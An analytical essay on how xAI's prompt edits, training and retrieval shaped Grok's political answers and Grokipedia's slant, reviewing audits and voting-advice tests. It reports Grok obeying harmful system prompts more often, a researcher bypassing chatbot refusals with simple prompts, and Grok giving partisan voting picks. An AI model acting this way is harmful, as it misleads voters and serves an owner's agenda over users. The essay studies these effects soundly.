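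xAI could check by putting the questions from *Emergent Misalignment* to the July model and to the version before it, with no political instructions in the prompt. If the July model gave malicious answers and the earlier one didn't, training would be at least partly to blame. If neither did, the prompt would look like the whole cause, unless the model needed a thread like the ones on X to set it off.

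### Training compared with prompting

An owner who wants different answers can change the prompt, the post-training or the pretraining text.

| | System prompt | Post-training | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Minutes | Days or weeks | Months |
| Where it applies | Products that use that prompt | Every product that runs the model, including the API | The same, and later models built on that base |
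| What removes it | Another edit | Further training | A new base model |
| What outsiders can see | The wording, if xAI publishes it or users extract it | Changed answers | Changed answers in a new model, with many possible causes |

Musk tends to promise quick fixes, and only changing the system prompt can deliver one within a day. Changes made through training last longer and are harder for users to get around, because there is no instruction to find or override. But xAI releases a new model every few months, and when it changes the base model, it has to repeat the post-training, although it can reuse its old examples and ratings.

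Outsiders may not notice that a model has been retrained, or may only suspect it, as The Decoder did in April 2025. The known cases of owners changing a model's behavior therefore probably overrepresent prompt edits relative to retraining.

Training can also give the system prompt more influence over a model's behavior. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 follows system prompts better than earlier models did and, as a side effect, obeys harmful ones more often. In xAI's audit, Grok 4 cooperated with misuse at a rate of 0.16 when the system prompt encouraged it, compared with 0.32 for Grok 4.20. The owner of such a model can steer it more easily with a single sentence, but a careless sentence in the prompt can also do more damage.

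## Grokipedia and the politics of its articles

Four months after Musk said that Grok would rewrite the corpus of human knowledge, xAI published an encyclopedia that Grok had written. Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia, which volunteers write. Researchers can compare articles with the same title on the two sites, which makes Grokipedia's politics easier to measure than a chatbot's.

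In December 2024, Musk called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and told people to stop donating to it. In a later post, quoted in *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), he called it an "extension of legacy media propaganda" because its editors accept newspapers he distrusts as sources. His complaint has some support: DW, the German broadcaster, mentions a Harvard study and a report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found some left-wing bias in Wikipedia. An encyclopedia somewhat to the right of Wikipedia might therefore be closer to neutral. But Musk promised much more, writing in a post quoted in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) that Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy".

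### How Grok writes and edits

Musk said on 31 October that his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. Triedman and Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles within three days of the launch and measured how close each was in meaning to its Wikipedia counterpart. (Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial arm of the foundation behind Wikipedia.) About 56% of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these averaged 90% similarity. The rest averaged 77%, but some of them were also copies. For example, an article on an Indian power station kept Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

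Grok mostly left articles about sport, computing and biology alone, and rewrote those about people, politics, history and religion. Among 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 93% had no notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia, compared with 44% of all articles. This pattern would fit an attempt by xAI to change Wikipedia's politics. But Grok also tended to rewrite the articles that Wikipedia rates most highly, so xAI may just have put more work into the subjects it considered important.

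xAI hasn't published the instructions it gave Grok for writing the articles. The Decoder looked for signs of them in the article on the AfD, a German far-right party that Musk has publicly supported. When the same model described the party outside Grokipedia, it used terms such as "racism" and "antisemitism", which were missing from the Grokipedia article. The Decoder concluded that internal prompts seemed to tell Grok to "avoid Wiki" and to play down charged language. Triedman and Mantzarlis's figures fit the first part of this. Grokipedia cited Wikipedia and its sister sites only 445 times, about once in every 100,000 citations, even though it had taken more than half of its articles from Wikipedia.

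The AfD comparison roughly isolates the effect of the instructions, since they differed while the model stayed the same. It covers only one subject, and Grok might have written a different article on another day. Still, it is the most direct evidence that people at xAI chose some of Grokipedia's slant, rather than all of it coming from Grok's training.

Readers can't edit the articles. They suggest changes through a form, and Grok decides whether to accept them. In the early months, a typical decision took about three minutes. Automated accounts also proposed changes. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that the company seems to have rewritten much of the site on 14 March 2026. All of this stopped around 24 April. DiResta and Robertson checked 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit and found no decision from the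 previous three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the text. In June, the article on SpaceX still didn't mention the company's stock-market listing.

As of August, Musk hadn't posted about Grokipedia since February. In late September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was checking articles and processing suggestions again. If Musk wanted to control the encyclopedia's content, he didn't use that control for about five months. The articles still reached readers in the meantime. The site had an estimated 6.7 million visits in June, and a count published in March had found about 356,000 citations of it in the answers of AI systems such as ChatGPT, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia.

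### The sources behind the articles

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the sources that the two encyclopedias cite. They used a list on which Wikipedia's editors classify 880 websites by reliability, with some "blacklisted".

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
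| The same, only for articles without an adaptation notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result without this list, which Musk would say is part of what is wrong with Wikipedia. They used reliability scores that outside researchers had compiled from several sets of expert ratings. Grokipedia's articles are longer and have about twice as many citations in total, so they have more chances to include a bad one. That could explain a doubling in the last row of the table, but hardly a thirteenfold increase.

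Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These are a tiny fraction of Grokipedia's citations, and its sources as a whole don't look like those an American conservative would choose. It cited Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, 2,903 times and the right-wing site Breitbart 566 times. It also relied more on academic websites than Wikipedia does. xAI seems to have removed most of Wikipedia's restrictions on sources without replacing them with a consistent political preference.

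Grokipedia cited conversations between X users and Grok as sources, which gave users an unplanned way to influence its articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 of these citations. One supports a sentence near the start of the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The user had begun that conversation by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

A rightward shift does appear in the news outlets that Grokipedia cites. For *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (2026), Mohammadi and Yasseri started with the 20,000 most-edited articles on English Wikipedia and found usable Grokipedia versions of 17,790. They gave each article the average political score of the news outlets it cited, from −1 (left) to 1 (right), with more weight for outlets it cited more often. They then subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's. *How Similar Are Grokipedia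 and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the scale in more detail.

About 34% of the Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, and their sources had nearly the same political leaning. The other 66% differed much more, and their sources were further to the right than Wikipedia's on average, although many individual articles shifted left. Even in this group, the outlets that Grokipedia cited most were predominantly left-leaning. The rightward shift was largest in articles on religion, history, and literature and art, rather than politics, which is surprising if the purpose was to correct political coverage.

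The 2025 version suggested that the pattern might reflect "a systematic decision by the creators". The published version sensibly leaves this out, since a list of sources can't show who decided what. The scores also depend only on which outlets an article cites, not on how it uses them, so an article that cites Fox News to dispute its reporting gets the same score as one that cites it with approval.

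### The slant of the text

In *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026) scored the text itself, but for only six pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles, on abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. They used a classifier trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles to tell left-leaning writing (a score near 0) from right-leaning writing (near 1). Grokipedia scored further right than Wikipedia on all six subjects. Both scored left of the middle on most of them, though Grokipedia reached about 0.6 on cannabis and gun control.

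Eibl and colleagues also looked at the first 18% of each article, roughly the share of a web page that people read. Left-leaning sentences were about equally prominent there in the two encyclopedias, but right-leaning ones were more prominent in Grokipedia. Their examples show how crude the scores are. The classifier labelled as left-leaning a factual Grokipedia sentence that gave the death toll of the Sandy Hook school shooting and said the shooting renewed calls for federal action. The label probably reflects which newspapers tend to write about school shootings.

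*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru et al., 2026) compares the openings of 395 pairs of articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. Grokipedia's openings mostly resembled Wikipedia's, except in American politics, where they contained more praise and less about disputes. These results suggest that Grokipedia is flattering to politicians, but not that it favors one political side.

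In a larger study, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) tried to find out which politicians benefit. They collected the articles on 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023, and had four language models rate each article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The models judged 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles to be biased.

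They then estimated how the ratings varied with the politics of each person's party, which political scientists had scored on nine dimensions. Grokipedia's rating rose by 0.221 points for each standard deviation the party was further to the economic right, with the other dimensions held equal. Wikipedia showed no significant effect. Higher party scores on support for LGBT equality were associated with less favourable articles on Grokipedia (−0.095) and more favourable ones on Wikipedia (+0.077). These results fit Musk's politics fairly well, but Grokipedia's articles were also more favourable to politicians from parties committed to democratic norms, which is not a right-wing bias.

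The four models differed a lot in strictness. Claude called only 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek called 87% neutral. No humans checked whether the ratings were right. But all four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. Grok judged 70% of Wikipedia's articles to be neutral and 66% of Grokipedia's. The gap is small, but one might have expected Grok to favour its own writing. Like the AfD comparison, this suggests that Grok applies a somewhat different standard when it isn't writing for Grokipedia.

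### Scoring a politician's biography

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), by Koch and Posztos, is the most informative audit about Musk's influence. They compared the biographies of Republican and Democratic politicians on the two encyclopedias, 1,162 of them in February 2026 and 1,614 on 8 November, five days after the midterm elections. The politicians range from Andrew Jackson, president in the 1830s, to current members of Congress.

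Koch and Posztos split each biography into sentences and gave each sentence to a classifier called Political DEBATE. It estimates the probability that a given statement follows from a text. For every sentence, they tested the statements "The author of this text supports conservatives" and "The author of this text supports liberals". If these have probabilities *c* and *l*, the lean of a biography with *n* sentences is

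$$\text{lean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - l_i)$$

A positive lean means that the author seems to side with conservatives. The lean shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's.

For example, Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once a heartbeat is detectable. Grokipedia's version of the sentence begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The estimated probability that the author supports conservatives is 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. No careful reader would be that certain from one phrase, so the scores of single sentences mean little. Averaged over the whole biography, DeWine's lean rises from 0.056 on Wikipedia to 0.182 on Grokipedia, which is typical for a Republican.

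In February, 89% of the Republican biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. Only 53% of the Democratic ones were, and their average shift was 0.001. The average shift was 0.002 across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, most of which have nothing to do with American politics.

Grokipedia's biographies of Democrats contained more language that seemed to support liberals and more that seemed to support conservatives, in almost equal amounts, so the two cancelled out in the Democrats' average. In the biographies of Republicans, only the conservative language increased. A check that used no language model gave a similar result. Phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but not in its biographies of Democrats. The results were also similar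 in November, before the March rewrite, when the average shift was 0.125 for the same Republicans and 0.000 for the same Democrats.

### Why the spectrum looks stretched

Koch and Posztos argue that the politicians' own ideology explains these results better than favouritism towards Republicans does. To measure ideology, they used DW-NOMINATE scores for 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress. Political scientists calculate these scores from roll-call votes, which record how each member voted, so the scores don't depend on anything written in an encyclopedia. Members who vote alike get similar scores, from about −1 for the most liberal to about 1 for the most conservative.

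On both sites, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the article's author seems, but this apparent lean rises about twice as steeply on Grokipedia. It rises by 0.437 per unit of DW-NOMINATE there and by 0.210 on Wikipedia, a ratio of 2.08 (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 2.17). The ratio stays between 1.94 and 2.33 within each party, in the February data alone, and among the articles closest to Wikipedia's in length, so the greater length of Grokipedia's articles doesn't explain the difference.

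If Grokipedia had simply moved everyone to the right, the gap between the sites would be the same for every politician and the two slopes would be equal. Instead the gap depends on how the politician voted:

$$\text{lean shift} = 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{DW-NOMINATE score}$$

| Politician's score | Predicted lean shift |
|---|---|
| −0.6 (very liberal) | −0.069 |
| −0.3 | −0.001 |
| 0 | 0.067 |
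| 0.3 | 0.135 |
| 0.6 (very conservative) | 0.203 |

The biographies of the most liberal politicians move left and those of conservatives move right, so Koch and Posztos describe the spectrum as stretched. Democrats' biographies don't move on average because the formula gives a shift of zero at a score of about −0.3, and the average Democrat in the sample is presumably near that score.

The 0.067 in the formula makes the stretching asymmetrical. A politician with a score of 0.6 moves about three times as far as one with a score of −0.6. Grokipedia seems to have moved the spectrum to the right as well as stretching it, so "stretched, not shifted" is too generous a summary of these numbers. The size of the rightward shift is uncertain, because the zero point of DW-NOMINATE isn't necessarily the political centre and the classifier may respond more strongly to conservative phrases.

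A moderate Democrat's biography might not differ much between Grokipedia and Wikipedia, but a very liberal Democrat's biography seems to have a more liberal author on Grokipedia. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Grokipedia is a vehicle for Musk's opinions, because he would be unlikely to choose this pattern if he wanted to discredit the left. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

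This is hard to reconcile with Vlahos and colleagues' finding that Grokipedia is less favourable to socially liberal politicians. Their sample covers the whole world, which may explain some of the difference. Koch and Posztos also acknowledge that their classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one, which may also contribute. If an article described a congresswoman's progressive positions at length and then the objections to them, the classifier might label it liberal while a reader might find it hostile. A possible example, from Triedman and Mantzarlis, is Grokipedia's introduction to Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat, which mentions "notable controversies", including the backlash when she called Israel a "racist state".

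### The campaign-spending test

Koch and Posztos also tested directly whether Grokipedia favours politicians whom Musk has supported. His political committee, America PAC, reported spending more than $270 million in the 2024 and 2026 elections. Koch and Posztos compared the 27 Republicans in races where it had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in races where it had spent less than that but other outside groups had spent at least $1 million.

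Grokipedia's biographies of the Republicans in races that received Musk's money were 0.172 further right than Wikipedia's, and the comparison group's were 0.156 further right. The difference of 0.016 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.039 to 0.072, so it could easily be chance. Grokipedia also didn't edit more of the first group's articles during the campaign (22%, against 26% of the comparison group's).

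This is good evidence that nobody at xAI singled out the articles on Musk's candidates and made them much more flattering to conservatives. The top of the interval is half the average shift for other Republicans (0.144), so an extra shift larger than that is unlikely. With only 58 politicians, the test could have missed a smaller one.

The test can't detect a favour that Musk did for all Republicans, because the comparison group would have received it too. For example, an instruction to describe conservatives in their own terms would raise both numbers equally. America PAC's spending is also an imperfect guide to whom Musk likes, since campaign committees spend on close races. Grokipedia was also frozen from late April until September 2026, so there was little opportunity to adjust its articles during the midterm campaign.

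Musk's influence might also show up in subjects he cares about more than he does about individual candidates for Congress. Grokipedia's article on the British prime minister Keir Starmer included a criticism of his record as chief prosecutor that, as Triedman and Mantzarlis point out, Musk had made himself. Its article on Wikipedia used forms of the word "bias" dozens of times, according to Michigan Public (2025), and alleged a "left-leaning slant". These articles are suggestive, as is the one on the AfD, but people went looking for them because of Musk's opinions, and nobody has counted the articles on his favourite subjects that show no such slant.

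A better test would pair each subject that Musk had posted about before Grokipedia opened with a similar one that he had ignored. The AfD, for example, could be paired with another European party that has the same politics. If the articles on Musk's subjects had moved further towards his views than the others, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to a general tendency of the model.

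### The missing comparison with other models

Koch and Posztos say they can't tell whether other language models would write the biographies in the same way. This is the study's most serious gap as evidence that developers can choose how their models behave. Most of the other audits have the same gap because they compare Grokipedia only with Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors argue until they settle on wording that both sides can tolerate, and a single model writing without that process might produce more one-sided biographies no matter who owned it.

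Researchers could check this by giving Grok, ChatGPT and Claude the same sources, asking each for a neutral encyclopedia biography, and scoring the results the same way. If all three produced a slope of around 0.4, the stretching would be common to language models in general and would not be evidence of Musk's influence. If only Grok did, its training would be the likely cause. If Grok's slope were close to Wikipedia's with only a neutral request, the best explanation would be the instructions that xAI wrote for Grokipedia. The experiment would also show whether the rightward part of the shift, 0.067, is specific to Grok. That part matters more than the slope for judging Musk's influence, because he complained that Wikipedia was too far to the left, not that it made politicians sound too much alike.

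## Tests of Grok's political answers, 2025 to 2026

Grok's replies are harder to score than Grokipedia's articles, and three tests of them produced results that look contradictory at first. In 2025 the New York Times found that Grok had moved right on economics and left on abortion. In June 2026 the Washington Post found that Grok's answers split almost evenly between left and right. That October, the research group Convovo asked Grok whom to vote for, and it chose Republicans about eleven times as often as Democrats.

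### Two answers Musk complained about

On 17 June 2025 Grok told an X user that right-wing attacks accounted for most of the deadly incidents of political violence in the United States. In the exchange, which Gizmodo reproduced, Grok cited Reuters and the Government Accountability Office and warned that biased reporting might distort the picture. Musk called the answer false and added, "Working on it." Another user then asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk. Xataka On's *'Major Fail'* reports that Grok didn't fully agree, because its analysis relied on "academic and think tank data, not media narratives".

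Within three days of the complaint, Musk had promised a major update, according to Gold. On 6 July, 19 days after the complaint, xAI gave Grok a new prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Decoder reports that when the Times later put the question to Grok under that prompt, it answered that "data and analysis suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

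Musk got the answer he wanted, but it had less support than the old one. NPR noted that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence since at least 2001, so it is hard to say the edit made Grok more accurate.

The other answer changed much faster. On 10 July, just after the launch of Grok 4, Musk saw that Grok had named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. According to Latin Times, Grok's proposed remedies included regulating social media platforms. Musk owns one such platform, X. "Sorry for this idiotic response," he wrote. "Will fix in the morning." eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that by the next morning Grok was warning about low fertility rates instead. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) notes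 that this was Musk's own position.

The match is slightly weaker evidence because Musk hadn't said what Grok should have answered. The Daily Beast noted that he had previously named declining birthrates, Democratic state judges and empathy as the biggest threats to the West, so at least three answers would have seemed to match his views. Still, Grok gave one of them within a day of his promise, and I doubt that was a coincidence.

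The cause of the change is less clear. xAI edited the prompt on 11 July, which would fit the timing, and an instruction to distrust the media might have made Grok drop an answer about misinformation. eWeek reports that a July update told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts. That would explain more, but the prompt that users extracted from Grok 4 that month didn't mention him. The answer could also have changed without an edit. Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions on contested questions that week, so if @grok was already running that model, it could have found his posts about birth rates, or his complaint, by itself. The violence answer is better evidence of deliberate control, because the Times reproduced the change under controlled conditions.

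### Rerunning the old prompts

The Times published its test in September 2025. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They asked the questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. According to eWeek, the test produced thousands of answers.

When asked the violence question under the prompt of 16 May, Grok said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics", but under the prompt of 6 July it blamed the left. If the reporters used the same model both times, only the prompt can explain a consistent difference between the two sets of answers. Comparing @grok's public replies from May and July couldn't have shown this, because xAI might have retrained the model in between and the posts Grok was reading had certainly changed.

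By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times that FlowingData quotes. That means at least 21 answers moved in the direction Musk wanted, about 14 moved in the other direction, and at most six did not move.

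The answers didn't move steadily, either. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts shifted them significantly to the left, and a later one reversed this within days. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness on the evening of 8 July. The 8 July version answered the Times that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". The 11 July version, which had new instructions to be independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly, called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two. xAI restored the "politically incorrect" line on 15 July.

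These reversals strengthen the evidence that the prompt caused the shifts. A single shift to the right could have many causes, but an unrelated cause would be unlikely to reverse direction each time xAI edited the prompt.

The leftward movement on social issues is harder to explain. The July prompts may have encouraged Grok to be outspoken as well as to distrust the media. If Grok had learned left-leaning views on abortion in training, it would then have stated them more bluntly, and a scorer would have recorded a shift to the left. Whatever the reason, an instruction that moves a third of the answers in the opposite direction to the one intended gives a developer only crude control. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok was "not that easy to control" and that it criticised Musk and his positions every day.

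The Times also put the questions to the version that xAI sold to businesses, which ran without these political instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices, which seems right for the economic answers. However, most studies place ChatGPT and Gemini somewhat left of centre, as eWeek mentions, so the business version may have leaned slightly left too.

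Rerunning a prompt through the API leaves out the threads, the search results and the restored instructions of 8 July, and xAI may have replaced the model since. The violence question shows how much a rerun can differ from what users saw. In June, @grok answered it readily and named the right. When the Times reran the question under the May prompt, which was apparently still in force in June, Grok declined to judge. Something other than the published prompt must account for that difference, perhaps the search results or variation between runs. The test therefore measures the effect of xAI's edits better than it recreates what users saw. Because it compares whole prompts, each with many lines, it also can't show which line caused a difference.

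### Counting one-sided answers

In June 2026, Washington Post reporter Kevin Schaul compared several chatbots by asking the models behind them about divisive political issues. He used questions that researchers had designed for this purpose, and the models had to answer in 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) gives the scores.

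| Model or company | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The Post wrote that even models marketed as conservative, including Grok, cited left-leaning arguments more often. For Grok, the difference was probably two answers, which is too few to show that it leans either way. OpenAI's model gave only a right-leaning position in one answer, which made up 3% of its total, so there were probably about 30 questions. Every percentage in the table fits that number. Grok would then have given 12 answers with only a left-leaning position and 10 with only a right-leaning one.

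Schorr calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced models. Gemini gave both sides in about 28 of its 30 answers. Grok took one side in about 22, more often than Claude or Gab's model did, and was balanced overall only because its left-leaning and right-leaning answers nearly cancelled out. Someone who asks Grok only about gun control may therefore get a one-sided answer, even if Grok takes the other side on taxes.

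Grok gave about ten right-leaning answers, while the other five models together gave about four. Gab also has a right-wing audience, but its model gave 15 left-leaning answers and only one right-leaning answer. Evidently, a company can want a conservative chatbot and still fail to produce one. Something xAI did, or something in Grok's training data, led Grok to give more right-leaning answers than Gab's model did.

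The Post's 30-word limit makes it hard to present both sides, although Gemini did so almost every time. The scoring also counts positions without regard to how well the facts support them. If one side is right, an accurate answer is scored as one-sided, and a chatbot can improve its score by adding a bad argument for the other side.

### Whom to vote for

On 21 October 2026, less than two weeks before the midterm elections, Convovo worked with Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, to ask Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom the user should vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governorships. Convovo queried the models through their APIs and allowed them to search the web. It named each race without listing the candidates, and told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge or merely describe both sides. It asked about each race three times, so each model gave 1,437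 answers.

The researchers' software looked for a refusal or a name at the start of each answer and matched names to a list of candidates. People checked the unclear answers. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) uses the group's public data and counts 1,038 answers in which Grok picked a Republican or a Democrat. Grok picked the Republican in 952 of them (91.7%). GPT made 1,111 such picks, of which 1,082 (97.4%) were for the Democrat.

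Those percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. With all 1,437 answers in the denominator, they are quite a bit lower.

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 (66.2%) | 29 (2.0%) |
| Democrat | 86 (6.0%) | 1,082 (75.3%) |
| Refusal | 375 (26.1%) | 313 (21.8%) |
| Independent or other | 24 (1.7%) | 13 (0.9%) |

Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) states that Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers. The correct figure is about two thirds, because Grok refused in roughly a quarter of them. When the models did choose between the main parties, Grok almost always picked the Republican and GPT the Democrat, and they agreed in fewer than 10% of the races. Both were asked about the same candidates, so candidate quality can't explain why they favored opposite parties.

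A forced choice shows the direction of a preference but shows little about its strength. A model that rated every Republican at 51 out of 100 and every Democrat at 49 would choose the Republican every time, but the Post's scoring would probably place it close to neutral. This difference may partly explain why Grok looked balanced in June and overwhelmingly Republican in October. Asking three times doesn't reveal how strong a preference is, because a model with a slight but stable preference gives the same answer each time.

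OpenAI told TechCrunch that the API test didn't represent people's experience of ChatGPT, which it says is objective by default. The objection is partly right, because both companies' consumer apps refused to answer Convovo's question, and few voters would ban chatbots from hedging. However, Parikh said he got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts and received similar recommendations. The API also matters because other companies build products on it and may not add their own refusals. Begeek cites a Pew figure that about 8% of Americans already use chatbots for election news.

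Small changes to a voting question can produce very different results. In November 2025, X users gave Grok a sample ballot for Virginia, and it recommended Democrats for every office. PJ Media (2025), a conservative site, tried part of a California ballot, and Grok recommended supporting Governor Gavin Newsom's redistricting measure. The evidence is a few screenshots from people looking for left-wing bias, but these tests are the closest earlier match to Convovo's question, and they gave the opposite result.

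*LLMs as voting advice machines* describes a test of how well models match voters to parties. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended Democrats 45.0% of the time and Republicans 48.3%, and refused 6.7% of the time, the lowest refusal rate of the 12 models. Gemini 3 Flash refused 91.7% of the time. A model can do well on such a test by following the voter's views, whatever its own political lean. Convovo gave the models no information about the voter, so they had to supply the criteria themselves.

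*Grok Chose Reform*, by endhitz, reports that in a British test before local elections, a single follow-up prompt was enough to make Grok recommend Reform UK, a right-wing party. In the company Vetto's neutrality test for Brazil's 2026 election, an imaginary user also presses the models to take a side, and the test checks whether they decline without revealing a preference.

### What Grok read before choosing

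Grok stopped making most of its recommendations when Convovo turned off web search. In a pilot with 30 races, Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, and refused to choose in five races. Parikh interpreted this to mean that GPT's choices were largely determined by its weights, while Grok's depended on its searches and sources.

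The researchers then repeated the test with all 479 races and gave the models each candidate's name and party. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, compared with 43 for GPT. This makes it unlikely that Grok had refused in the pilot merely because it didn't know who was running. But the researchers had changed both the search and the information in the question, so any difference from the main test could be due to either change or both.

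Grok's sources were unusual. Begeek reports that X appeared in 41% of its answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39%, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Grok also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia and OpenSecrets. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

One innocent explanation is that most news organisations don't tell people how to vote, whereas activist groups publish recommendations for many races, so a search for advice on an obscure congressional seat tends to find the activists' guides. This can't be the full explanation, because progressive groups publish such guides too, and GPT's searches for the same races turned up different sources. The companies use different search systems, and one may rank partisan guides higher than the other does.

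GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime. Someone who compares candidates on border security will often reach a different conclusion from someone who compares them on abortion, even if both read accurate sources.

This complicates Parikh's distinction between weights and search, because a model's training influences the queries it writes. Grok may have a political lean that doesn't show when it refuses to answer but does when it has to decide what to look up. Its refusals mean only that the test couldn't detect a preference, not that Grok is neutral, and three Democratic picks are far too few to establish a preference.

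Swapping the models' sources would help show whether Grok's lean comes from the pages it retrieves or from the model itself. Researchers could save the pages that Grok and GPT each retrieved, turn off search, and give each model the other's pages. The lean would come from the sources if Grok then backed Democrats, and from the model if it kept backing Republicans. The hardest part may be finding a wording that Grok doesn't refuse to answer.

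Another possible cause is text added to the researchers' requests. Convovo didn't add a system prompt, but 林 reports that each request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens, equivalent to around 900 words of ordinary English, that the researchers hadn't written and could neither read nor remove. These may be hidden instructions, as Begeek suggests, but that isn't established. In 2025 xAI published a short text that it placed before API requests, and a model also needs a description of its search tools, which could easily run to hundreds of words. Researchers could compare the number of extra tokens with search on and off. If most of them disappeared when search was off, they would probably be tool descriptions.

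An instruction about which sources to trust or avoid would fit the results much better than an order to support Republicans. It would have no effect without search, and it could change the recommendations a lot without mentioning a party. An order to support Republicans would fit badly because Grok more readily chose the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a major controversy. Grok also usually compared both candidates, while GPT sometimes looked up only the Democrat. There is no direct evidence of an instruction about sources, but xAI has written similar ones before.

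### Whether the lean moved out of the prompt

In 2025 Grok's lean to the right largely disappeared when the Times removed xAI's political instructions. In October 2026 Convovo added no such instructions, and Grok still overwhelmingly chose Republicans. The obvious conclusion is that xAI, deliberately or not, had moved the lean from the prompt into the model or its searches.

Comparing Grok with OpenAI's models gives that conclusion some support. Percentages are hard to compare across tests, but within each test the models answered the same questions and were scored the same way. In the Times test, Grok without its prompt was about as neutral as ChatGPT. In the two 2026 tests, it was far to the right of OpenAI's models. Lucas Hansen of CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez in July 2025 that Grok was always more right-leaning than other chatbots, but he was presumably judging the public version, with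 its prompt.

OpenAI's models may also have shifted, which would widen the gap even if Grok hadn't changed. The questions differed too, since a model can give a cautious middle answer about government spending but not when it must name one candidate. GPT's results show how much the type of question can matter. The Times found ChatGPT fairly neutral in 2025, yet its successor chose the Democrat in 24 of 25 picks when it couldn't search. A forced choice might have shown the 2025 Grok to be similarly one-sided, in either direction, but Convovo tested only the later model.

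Grok 4.7 also had a new base model. It came out in September 2026, after the Post's test and more than a year after the prompts that the Times examined. Different pretraining data could have changed its political answers without anyone at the company intending it. Outsiders also cannot match the October result to a dated edit, as they could in July 2025, because the company had stopped updating its public prompts.

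Grok made so few recommendations without retrieval that its Republican recommendations seem to have come mainly from retrieval rather than from the weights. This evidence covers only voting advice. Testing whether Grok's opinions in general had moved would require putting the 41 NORC questions to Grok 4.7 with and without the old prompts, and with search on and off. If its answers stayed to the right with neither the old prompts nor search, that would point to training.

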